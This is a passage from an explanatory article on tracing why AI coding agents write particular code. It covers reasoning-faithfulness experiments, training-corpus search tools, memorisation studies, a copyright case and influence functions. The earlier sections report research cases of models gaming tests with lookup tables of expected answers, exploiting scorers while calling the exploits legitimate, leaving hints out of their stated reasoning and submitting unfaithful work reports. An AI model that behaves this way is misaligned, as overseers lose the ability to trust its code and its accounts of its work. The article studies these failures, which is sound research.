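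These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. In Young's main method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method counted any reasoning with a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", as an acknowledgement and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (phrases, then panel) |
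|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Attached data contain the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate by the first method and the highest by the second. Reasoning recorded with this hint usually mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 often judged that the answer wasn't based on the professor's opinion. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human labels, so it is unclear which is more accurate.

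Some answers may also have moved to the target by chance, which would lower some of the acknowledgement rates. The sixth hint, which only reordered the options, moved 186 of 5,976 answers to the target. If chance moved as many answers in the test that used the model's supposed earlier choice as the hint, it would account for 186 of that test's 650 cases. Excluding those cases could raise the acknowledgement rate from 35.5% to about 50%.

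DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the hosted version of the model may have changed. The two figures are therefore a poor basis for deciding how far to trust DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in a coding session.

Young also cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds for code, it would make attribution harder, because most of an agent's context, such as existing files and project rules, is meant to help.

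### Shortcuts in code

Experiments on programming tasks have found similar omissions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, to repair programs while showing it some of the tests that would score its work. The model often responded with a lookup table of the expected answers to those tests instead of a program that solved the problem. Such code passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning often described generic debugging and did not mention the table.

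The researchers also tried three training methods meant to tie the reasoning more closely to the answer. The model then mentioned the table more often in its reasoning but didn't necessarily stop using one. How openly a model writes about a shortcut therefore depends partly on its training, and a developer can change that openness without changing the code the model writes.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes submissions that exploited the scoring system, with reasoning that either omitted the exploit or presented it as legitimate or preventive. The second kind is harder to catch because a respectable-sounding reason can lead a reader to stop checking too early, whereas an unexplained piece of strange code may make them suspicious.

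*Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, a 2025 study of maths and coding tasks, looks for shortcuts whether or not the model's reasoning mentions them. It cuts the reasoning off at different points, makes the model answer immediately, and scores each answer. A model that is solving a hard problem should need most of its reasoning, while one that has found a loophole can score well almost from the start. A high early score can suggest that the written steps were unnecessary, but an easy problem would presumably produce much the same result.

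Reasoning can still affect code. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) checked individual claims in coding agents' reasoning and confirmed that false ones affected the resulting patch (the set of changes the agent submits). For example, an agent that wrongly concludes that a function never returns an empty list may leave out the code to handle one. Its reasoning is then factually wrong but faithful, and it explains the bug well.

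### When the model needs its reasoning

In response to the hint experiments, METR argues that reasoning can be useful evidence even when it is incomplete. It compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad, where a model has to write the intermediate steps of anything it can't work out in a single step. Those steps should then be visible. Anthropic's hints required no intermediate steps, because a model told that the answer is A can simply answer A.

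METR therefore made some of its clues harder to use. One showed a line from a supposed grading program, `(val * 7 - 12) == 37`, from which the model had to work out that the answer was 7. Another involved counting the characters in a sentence. The questions were difficult maths problems with whole-number answers. METR used only problems that the model had failed all ten times it tried them, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. It also tested whether each model could solve the clue without writing any reasoning.

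For clues that the models couldn't solve that way, METR examined 21,272 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. It found only three in which the reasoning plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue, and those may have been labelling errors.

This standard is looser than Anthropic's. In one of METR's illustrations, the reasoning attributes a calculation to a dream and then carries it out in full. This passes METR's test because the steps are visible, but it misstates where the numbers came from, which is what an attribution study is meant to establish. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even with difficult clues.

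METR also gave the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, to OpenAI's o3 model and asked it whether the first model had used a clue. This detector caught 99.3% of runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs without one. It did almost as well on easy clues, which the reasoning often left out. Apparently the text looked different from an attempt made without a clue. As with detectors of AI-written commits, though, its flags would be less reliable if clue use were rare. If one run in 100 used a clue, about four out of five flags would be false.

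METR acknowledges that the setup was artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so METR had to instruct the models firmly to use them. The result also concerns problems that a model can't solve without writing down steps. Many coding decisions, such as choosing a familiar setting or copying the style of a nearby file, probably don't need written reasoning. METR expects that complex plans will usually leave a trace in the text, but that simple influences may not.

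The reasoning in the Gemma experiment often left out the lookup table, even though such a table may look like a complex plan. This may be because code can also serve as a scratchpad. The model can copy each expected answer from the visible tests as it writes the table, without planning ahead.

A model's recorded reasoning is therefore one piece of evidence to weigh with others. METR's investigators treated it this way in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had the agents' transcripts but wrote only of what "seemed" to have motivated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

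### Reasoning that users don't see

The experiments above mostly used the full reasoning, but users may get less. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of it, while the developer of a closed model decides whether its service returns the full text, a summary or nothing. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it withheld the full reasoning and showed ChatGPT users a summary. A session log can store only what the coding tool receives, so the "reasoning" in a log may be a summary of a longer text that the user never saw. That summary may omit the real cause even if the full reasoning mentioned it.

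A model's final answer can leave out a hint that its reasoning mentions. Using a keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, when the hint influenced the answer, models acknowledged it only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Its setup is so close to Young's that it adds little independent support.

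Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression of what the model had acknowledged. At least some of the gap may have a simpler explanation. The prompt asked the model to select one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter has no natural place for a remark about a professor. Either way, someone who sees only the answer misses most of the acknowledgements.

Access to the full reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

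### Explanations written afterwards

A developer can also ask an agent why it wrote a particular line after the code is written. The answer can't have influenced the code. The model generates it from whatever is in its context at that point, which may no longer include the original reasoning. Another model might infer the same explanation from the code alone.

Some evidence about such accounts comes from coding agents' reports on their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate example, an agent said its change would ensure that certain database tables existed. The agent had made the change, but the new code called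 a routine that discarded every database command, and the user got the same error.

Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 25 of them, the agent had presented an unproven cause as established. One agent blamed a silent audio player on a specific browser function, although its tests hadn't separated that function from the rest of the audio system. These 25 claims are about how software behaves, so they are only indirect evidence of how well agents explain their own choices.

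An agent's admission isn't conclusive either, since a model may just be agreeing with a user who objects. Yang and colleagues therefore checked the admitted errors against the records. Of the 395 claims they began with, they left 56 unclassified because the records were inconclusive.

Many other claims are easy to check against the session log. If an agent says it ran the full test suite, the log should contain the command and its result. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the earlier steps of the session. It found 87% of the claims that people had labelled unfaithful, and 91% of its flags were correct. This approach wouldn't work for a claim about why the model preferred one line of code to another, because the log has no independent record of the cause.

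Asking the model to review its own work may not solve this. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* reports that a model could recognise certain mechanisms as ways of cheating the scorer, yet rationalised them when it evaluated its own actions. Models can also be too critical. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), models looked for illogical steps in their own earlier solutions, in a new session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning turned off, flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed such a step, but also 40 of the other 56, so catching all 13 is weak evidence that it could tell good reasoning from bad.

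An explanation requested afterwards is most useful when it mentions something specific. The explanation "I followed the existing helper functions" may be false, but an investigator can test it by removing those functions from the context, which she can't do with a vague explanation like "I chose the most robust approach".

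## Searching the training corpus for code that matches the output

If removing the existing helper functions from the context doesn't make `verify=False` any less likely, the model probably learned to write it in training. An obvious next step is to search the training corpus for similar code. The search has to handle billions of files and tolerate small changes, because the model may have renamed variables to suit the project.

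*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes HybridSourceTracker (HST), a system designed to search the training corpus for code that matches a model's output. A neural network first picks 100 candidates from the corpus. HST then ranks them by comparing fingerprints, a technique universities have long used to detect plagiarism in programming assignments.

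### Winnowing

The fingerprinting method, winnowing, reduces each file to a small set of numbers. It strips out comments and spaces, then cuts the remaining text into overlapping strings of five characters, so that `verify=False` becomes `verif`, `erify`, `rify=` and so on. It computes a hash for each string, slides a window along the hashes, and keeps the smallest hash in each window.

Suppose a tiny piece of code gives the hashes 17, 42, 8 and 23, and the window covers two hashes at a time:

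| Window | Hash kept |
|---|---|
| 17, 42 | 17 |
| 42, 8 | 8 |
| 8, 23 | 8 |

The fingerprints are 17 and 8. Suppose another file differs only at the start and has the hashes 99, 42, 8 and 23. Its fingerprints are 42 and 8. The two files share one of their three distinct fingerprints, so their similarity is 1/3. Identical windows always keep the same hash, so two files with a long enough passage in common must share a fingerprint. Gurioli and colleagues use windows of four hashes, so any shared passage of eight characters is long enough.

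Renaming a variable changes only the strings that overlap its name and leaves most fingerprints intact. Stripping out comments makes a match harder to hide with cosmetic edits, but it also discards details such as misspelt comments, which can be the best evidence of copying.

Winnowing alone is too slow for a full training corpus. Gurioli and colleagues found that searching ten times as many files took about 11 times as long.

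### How HST narrows the search

HST's neural network, SourceTracker, converts each snippet of code into a list of 1,024 numbers. During training, it learned to give 60-token fragments similar numbers to the full snippets they came from. Half of the fragments had some names changed. A database links snippets with similar numbers, so a search can follow these links towards the closest matches without checking every snippet. Gurioli and colleagues estimate that a search would take less than a second even with billions of snippets, but they extrapolated this from smaller collections.

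The researchers took 10 million random snippets from The Stack v2, an open collection of source code used to train the StarCoder2 model, and set aside a tenth of them for testing. Each test query was a fragment of a snippet in the search collection, so they knew which snippet the search should find. For half of the queries, a program looked for words of more than three letters that appeared at least three times in the fragment, and gave each a 20% chance of being replaced by a random string.

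The score is the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the true source comes first in the results, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and 0 if it is missing. These are the averages for a collection of 100,000 snippets, as percentages:

| Fragment length in tokens | Winnowing alone | SourceTracker alone | HST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20.4 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 46.0 | 21.9 | 35.0 |
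| 30 | 68.3 | 53.8 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 89.6 |
| 120 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 95.4 |
| 480 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 99.3 |

For very short fragments, HST does worse than winnowing alone, presumably because SourceTracker often leaves the true source out of its 100 candidates. From 60 tokens on, or about six lines of code, HST does better than either SourceTracker or winnowing alone. Renaming has little effect on HST, whose average score fell only from 72.6 to 68.6 when Gurioli and colleagues raised the chance of replacing an eligible word from 10% to 60%.

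The researchers did not test fragments with added, deleted or reordered statements. They explain that heavily edited code might derive from one file or combine coding habits from many, so it has no single correct source. Real model output raises the same problem. Because every query was taken from the collection, the scores measure how well HST finds a source known to be there, and they may not carry over to code that a model wrote. The collection was also tiny compared with a real training corpus, which would contain much more similar code.

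Gurioli and colleagues also had a language model rate the similarity of the wrong snippets that HST returned, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from about 1.4 for the shortest fragments to 2.6 for the longest. They suggest that such a snippet may have influenced the generated code, but no model had generated the fragments in this test, and each had a known source elsewhere. The ratings more likely reflect how much ordinary programs resemble each other, or several copies of the same code. Gurioli and colleagues say elsewhere that HST can't establish that a similarity comes from memorisation.

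### OLMoTrace

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace searches all of that data for exact matches to a model's output. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the data comprise 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning examples (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*).

The search uses an index called infini-gram, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, like words with the same beginning in a dictionary. Looking up a phrase by repeatedly halving the list takes about 40 steps, even with trillions of entries.

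For each position in a model's response, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the corpus, and drops any passage that lies inside a longer one. It keeps the passages whose tokens are rarest in combination, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the response, or 23 for a 450-token response. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, merges overlapping passages and repeated documents, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and response. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the passages and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

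OLMoTrace is less suitable for code than for prose because a matched passage can contain a line break or full stop only at its end. No match in a program can therefore run past the end of a line. Even if the whole download function came from one file, OLMoTrace would treat it as several separate matches, and it would keep only about three of them because the function has fewer than 60 tokens.

Exact matching also works poorly when names are changed. In tests by Gurioli and colleagues on renamed fragments, OLMoTrace scored 26.1 for 7 tokens, better than HST, but only 44.3 for 60 tokens. Each changed name splits a long match into short pieces that occur in many files. HST's scores include unaltered fragments, which slightly favours it in the comparison, but renaming lowers its scores too little to explain the gap.

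In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) built SimpleTrace, their own version of OLMoTrace, to check large batches of output. They say they had to reproduce OLMoTrace because only a wrapper for its index is public, although Liu and colleagues had called the system fully open-source. SimpleTrace covers the roughly 6 trillion tokens of Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute used to pre-train OLMo 3. Its index takes up 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build, so searching even a public corpus requires substantial computing resources.

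Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. In one of their own examples, an OLMo model solved a competition problem with a calculation that ended in 210, and OLMoTrace found the same calculation word for word in the fine-tuning data. The model may have reproduced the calculation from training or computed it independently, since any correct calculation in the same notation would look the same.

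### Searching other collections

An early research tool, WhyGen (2022), compared the model's internal activity instead of the text. It stored a compact record of this activity for each training example, then searched for the records closest to that of a new piece of code. Like HST, it needed the training data, but it also needed access to the model's internals.

GitHub Copilot's code referencing feature takes a suggestion and some of the surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, and searches for the same text in an index of public GitHub repositories. If there is a match, the user can see which files contain it and what licences they carry. Users can also have Copilot block matching suggestions. The download function is about 140 characters long, so a match would normally have to cover all of it and a little more. Because the index is separate from the training corpus, a matching file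 may have appeared on GitHub after the model's training ended. The index also leaves out private repositories and other websites, which may have supplied some of the training data.

Some assistants offer links to code similar to what they generate. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues, 2025) tested Bing Copilot and Google's Gemini on common programming tasks, such as encrypting text. The study used only tasks with a known solution on the web and excluded code so simple that it could easily match by chance. At least two people judged whether the code behind each link was a likely source. The results imply that Bing Copilot gave at least one link to a likely source in 115 of 175 tasks, and Gemini in 11 of 173.

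The links probably came from a web search run after the code was complete, so they don't record what the model used. When Bifolco and colleagues asked directly for sources, the assistant often replied that it had written the code itself.

Their examples also show which details make a match convincing. One piece of Python code contained the address of a page on a tutorial site, and one of the links led to identical code on that site. In another case, a tool for detecting copied code reported a 100% match, but the human judges rejected the link because some names, values and comments were different. The two pieces of code had the same structure, which is common in code that does the same simple job.

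### How much code models reproduce

Some recent models can reproduce large parts of public projects. For *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta gave 13 models written specifications based on 186 open-source projects and had them write each project from scratch, without internet access. They then split each model's code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens. If $G_{12}$ is the collection of runs in the generated code and $R_{12}$ the collection in the original project, the overlap is

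$$\frac{|G_{12}\cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|}.$$

| Model | Highest overlap on any project | Projects above 50% | Projects above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.5% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |

None of the other six models exceeded 50% overlap on any project. An overlap of 98% is very hard to explain without training on some copy of the project, because the models could not look it up and the specifications left out its internal design. An overlap of 15% or 30% is weaker evidence of such training, since independent programs with the same public functions would also share some runs. Claude Fable 5 was no more likely to pass all the tests on projects with more than 50% overlap than on the rest.

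To separate memorization from coincidence, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, compared pairs of models, one of which had received additional training on a known set of code. They gave both models the first line of a function from that set and some of the code before it, then had them write the rest. On one collection of Python functions, the model with the additional training reproduced 1.6% almost word for word, while an earlier version of the same model reproduced 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were reproduced nearly verbatim by the later version but not the earlier one. Without the comparison, about two-thirds of the later version's close matches would have been wrongly attributed, in all probability, to the additional training. The earlier version may have seen near-copies of these functions, or the code may simply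 have been predictable.

This stricter count gave between 0.3% and 1.0% across the models and programming languages tested. Meeus and colleagues also ran the code to find functions that behaved like the originals but looked different, which added another 0.3% to 3.4%. In one case, a training function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later model reproduced its logic in completely reorganised code, while the earlier one wrote something unrelated. For the largest model, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions whose behaviour only the later version had reproduced.

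The comparison is imperfect because the later models had trained on more than the functions in question and may have become better at programming in general. General improvement could explain why a model completes a predictable function correctly, but not easily why it reproduces arbitrary values for particular cities.

Both studies gave models tasks based on code that was probably or certainly in their training data. Copying seems to be rarer in ordinary use, at least for text. Barmina and colleagues tested three models that had not been fine-tuned for conversation. When the prompts were everyday sentences, 0.4% to 0.9% of the outputs shared a passage of at least 50 tokens with the training corpus, compared with 9.0% to 13.6% when the prompts were the openings of training documents.

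OLMo 3 produced such passages in 41.4% of its outputs when given no prompt. Of the 100 matching outputs that Barmina and colleagues inspected, 72 were programming exercises or other code. They had chosen outputs that matched in full or had the longest matches, so the sample isn't typical. Licence notices are another common result, and *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that code models memorised them far more often than any other type of text. Models tend to reproduce passages that occur many times in the corpus, which are also the hardest to trace to one file.

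### What a match leaves open

Code as short and conventional as `verify=False` matches many files by chance. Barmina and colleagues found that everyday sentences absent from the training corpora still shared passages with them, of 6.5 to 8 tokens on average and up to 49. The call `requests.get(url, verify=False)` is about ten tokens long, and chance matches of this length should be even more common in code, which is more repetitive than prose.

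A corpus search doesn't cover the agent's context, so it makes sense to search the session log first. Otherwise, an investigator might credit an old public repository with a line that the model copied from a file it had opened a minute earlier.

Suppose a corpus search found all four lines of the download function in 300 repositories. The oldest file might not be the original, because its author may have copied the function from a forum answer or from a repository that no longer exists. Git dates are also unreliable, because users can set them. For files in The Stack v2, an investigator can look up the repository, its history and the licences that a scanner detected. These records may be enough to credit the author of a particular copy, but they don't prove that the author wrote the code first.

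The model may also have learned from a different copy. Developers usually remove some duplicates before training, and an index of public code may include files that they removed or never had. Singling out one document is hard even with the right corpus. When Barmina and colleagues prompted models with the beginning of a training document, only 1.0% to 2.2% of the outputs reproduced its next 50 tokens, and most of the long matches came from other documents.

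Language models can complete some texts word for word that never appeared verbatim in their training data, according to an earlier finding cited in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025). To repeat that finding, the researchers took 1,000 sequences that a model had memorised and removed every exact copy from the training data for a new model. Near-copies could remain, and a model might assemble the exact text from several of them, in which case an exact match would have no single source.

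Finding no match doesn't rule out influence either. A text search can miss reorganised code, like the function with the values for cities. It would also miss advice in prose, such as a forum answer that tells readers to turn off the certificate check when a download fails. Thousands of such answers could make `verify=False` more likely, even if none of them contains the line the agent wrote.

A corpus search gives an investigator a list of files to test, either by retraining the model without them or by estimating the effect of doing so.

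### Matches in court and in disclosure rules

In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), programmers claimed that Copilot and Codex reproduced their code without their names and licence terms, in violation of a US law against removing copyright information. A lower court dismissed this claim because the output wasn't identical to the originals. On 16 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason.

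The appeals court held that a copy doesn't have to be identical, so trivial edits won't protect someone who strips the copyright notice from a work. The test is whether anyone removed the notice from a copy of an existing work. According to National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing*, an identical text without its notice can be evidence of removal. But the court concluded from the programmers' own description of Copilot that it creates new code, which never had a notice, rather than displaying stored copies as a search engine does.

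Since the court was deciding whether the complaint stated a valid claim, it relied on the programmers' allegations and did not examine how Copilot had produced any particular line. National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* notes that the court did not decide whether AI-generated code infringes copyright, and that the programmers' contract claims are still pending. The court also refused to consider whether the companies had unlawfully removed notices before training, because the programmers had not pursued that argument in the lower court.

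For most commercial models, outsiders can't run the corpus searches that might support such claims. Gurioli and colleagues say that HST is useless without access to the training data, and they call on developers to release the data or at least a searchable index. The law requires much less. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires a high-level summary of the datasets. A summary might describe the training data as public code repositories, which would cover every public file containing `verify=False` and nearly every other public program. Even a complete list of files would not show which of them affected a particular line of generated code.

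## Influence functions: estimating which training examples changed the output

A corpus search may return hundreds of files containing `verify=False` without showing whether any of them affected the model's output. The direct test, called leave-one-out retraining, is to remove one file from the corpus, retrain the model from scratch, and check whether it becomes less likely to generate that setting.

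Retraining without each candidate file is impractical for a large model, because every file needs its own training run. Each comparison also needs repeated runs, because training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples. Two models trained on identical data therefore still differ, probably by far more than the effect of one file among billions. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper about estimating influence with less computation, tested how removing each of 50 examples from a set of 1,024 would affect GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. Even this small test took 2,550 training runs: 50 with all the data and 50 without each example.

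Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a training example were removed, without retraining the model. They come from statistics, where researchers in the 1970s used them to work out how much a single observation affects an estimate. Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

### Gradients and curvature

Influence functions work with the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. For a language model, the loss of a piece of text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If the model gives `verify=False` a probability of 0.6, the loss is about 0.51. A higher probability would mean a lower loss.

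The gradient of the loss is a list that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The Hessian is a table with a row and a column for each weight. Its entries give the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move, so it describes how sharply the loss curves. A single example can move the weights a long way where the average training loss is nearly flat. It has less effect where the loss curves sharply, because even a small move would make the average loss over all the examples much worse.

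In the ideal case, training ends at a point where the gradients of all $n$ examples average to zero. Suppose one example $z$ then gets a little extra weight, $\epsilon$. The model settles at a new balance, and for small $\epsilon$ its weights $\theta$ shift by $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss, $\nabla_\theta$ the gradient and $H^{-1}$ the inverse of the Hessian. Multiplying this shift by the gradient at the query $q$, the output to explain, shows how the loss at $q$ responds:

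$$\mathcal{I}(z,q)=-\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

A negative influence means that extra weight on $z$ would make the output more likely, and a positive one means that it would make the output less likely. Some papers drop the minus sign or measure the probability instead of the loss, which reverses the meaning of the sign. Removing an example is about the same as changing its weight by $-1/n$ (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*), so the predicted change in the loss at $q$ is $-\mathcal{I}(z,q)/n$.

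### A case small enough to check

Suppose a model has a single weight, $\theta$, and always predicts $\theta$. Its loss on an example $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-x)^2$, so training on 1, 1 and 4 sets $\theta$ to their mean, 2. The gradient of the loss on the 4 is then $2-4=-2$. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient rises by 1 whenever $\theta$ does. Increasing the weight on the 4 would therefore raise the prediction at a rate of 2 per unit of weight. Removing the 4 changes its weight by $-1/3$, so the estimated change in the prediction is $-2/3$.

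Actually retraining on 1 and 1 gives a prediction of 1, a change of $-1$. The estimate is too small because the formula uses the curvature from before the removal, when there were three examples instead of two. For a mean of $n$ examples, the estimate is $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so the error shrinks as $n$ grows and is only 0.1% with 1,000 examples.

### Shortcuts for large models

The averaging model has a single best value, and training finds it. Large networks rarely reach a minimum, and their loss can curve downwards in some directions, in which case the formula no longer describes a stable minimum. Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related table that never represents downward curvature, and add a small constant along its diagonal, called damping. The inverse then always exists, but the estimate measures something somewhat different. *Where's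 the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, interprets influence as how strongly the finished model would respond to extra weight on an example, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining without it.

The Hessian's size is another obstacle. For GPT-2 small, the full matrix would have about 15 quadrillion entries and take up some 62 petabytes. K-FAC, a widely used approximation, treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs 2 million entries instead of a trillion. However, K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and treats a layer's inputs as unrelated to the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC, a corrected version, needs another pass through the training data.

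TrackStar estimates the curvature from how gradients vary across the training examples and the queries. GradSim ignores curvature and measures only how similar two gradients are. It takes the least compute of these methods, but it can't distinguish directions in which the weights change easily from directions in which the other examples strongly constrain them.

Gradients also take up a lot of space because each has as many numbers as the model has weights. Many programs therefore multiply them by random numbers to produce much shorter lists, which preserve the similarity between gradients only approximately. Some also scale every gradient to the same length so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate the ranking. Once the gradients are scaled this way, the score no longer estimates how much the loss would change. An investigator can still use it to rank training files,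 but not to estimate how much removing one would lower the chance of `verify=False`.

### A controlled evaluation

A high score may come from something incidental that a training example shares with the query. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested for this by choosing a property, removing every sentence they could find that had it, and training one model on the original corpus and another on what was left. If only the first model learned the property, that model must have learned it from the removed sentences, and a good influence method should rank them highly.

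Four of the properties were points of English grammar, and a program that analyses sentence structure found the relevant sentences in a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The models used the GPT-2 design and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues also tested facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, by removing sentences that mention both the country and the city, and sometimes also those that mention only one. For these tests, they trained an additional model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

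To check that the filtering worked, Sindlinger and colleagues compared the probability that each model gave to a correct sentence with the probability it gave to a nearly identical incorrect one. With the two largest training sets, filtering reduced the models to about the level of guessing on three of the four grammar points. It had much less effect on facts. The Wikipedia model got 20.5% of the 3,221 facts that its training data reasonably supported right, and filtering lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. Removing "Warsaw" from the corpus could even help the model name the capital of the Czech Republic, because "Warsaw" no longer competed with "Prague" as an answer. For the influence tests, the researchers kept only the queries that the unfiltered model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

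They then used GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC to score a sample of about 5 million training sentences, because scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much computation. The main score was the influence on the correct sentence minus the influence on the incorrect one. Subtracting cancels out whatever the two sentences share, the same precaution as asking why a model wrote `verify=False` rather than a closing bracket. For comparison, they ran BM25, a standard text search that ranks passages by the words they share with the query.

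The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property on average, for the best influence method and the models trained on the most data.

| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Top ten with the property | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few / all cars | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% | about the same |
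| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | Paris is in France / Germany | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France / Germany | 26% | lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammar points and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest. Text search won easily on reflexive pronouns because the two sentences differ only in the pronoun, so searching for sentences with "himself" was enough. It did badly on facts because the contrast likewise reduces the query to "France" against "Germany", and most sentences about France don't mention Paris. Its results on facts improved substantially without the contrast.

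Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the query. For example, a model could learn something useful for "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences under K-FAC on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% of the top ten were fragments without a main verb, such as a place name and a date, which looks more like a fault of the method. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the scaling of gradients, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

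These percentages are not quite error rates. The filtering showed that the removed sentences taught the property as a group, but not that any particular sentence mattered or that sentences outside the group were irrelevant, since a model may need sentences from inside and outside it. Removing only the ten highest-ranked sentences and retraining would have tested the rankings directly, but Sindlinger and colleagues did not do this. They also trained each model only once and used small models and ordinary prose, so the results may not carry over to large models that write code.

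For the download function, a similar experiment would remove every file with `verify=False` from a corpus and train a second model. If the second model rarely produced the setting, an influence ranking could help choose which removed files to examine. It might also identify prose advice that a text search would miss. But the top-ranked files could just as easily be ones that merely call `requests.get`.

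### Agreement with real retraining

Some methods predict the effect of removing one training example well when everything else in training stays the same. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, trained GPT-2 further on 512 short sequences, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out one sequence each time. They turned off the random elements of training. For each of 64 test passages, they compared the predicted and actual effects of the 50 removals. Predictions from the best version of the AdamW-influence method had an average rank correlation of 0.845 with the actual effects, compared with 0.833 for another method, MAGIC.

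However, the model made only 16 updates in this experiment, because it trained on batches of 32 sequences and went through the data once. Both methods also track the training run step by step, whereas the classic formula uses only the finished model.

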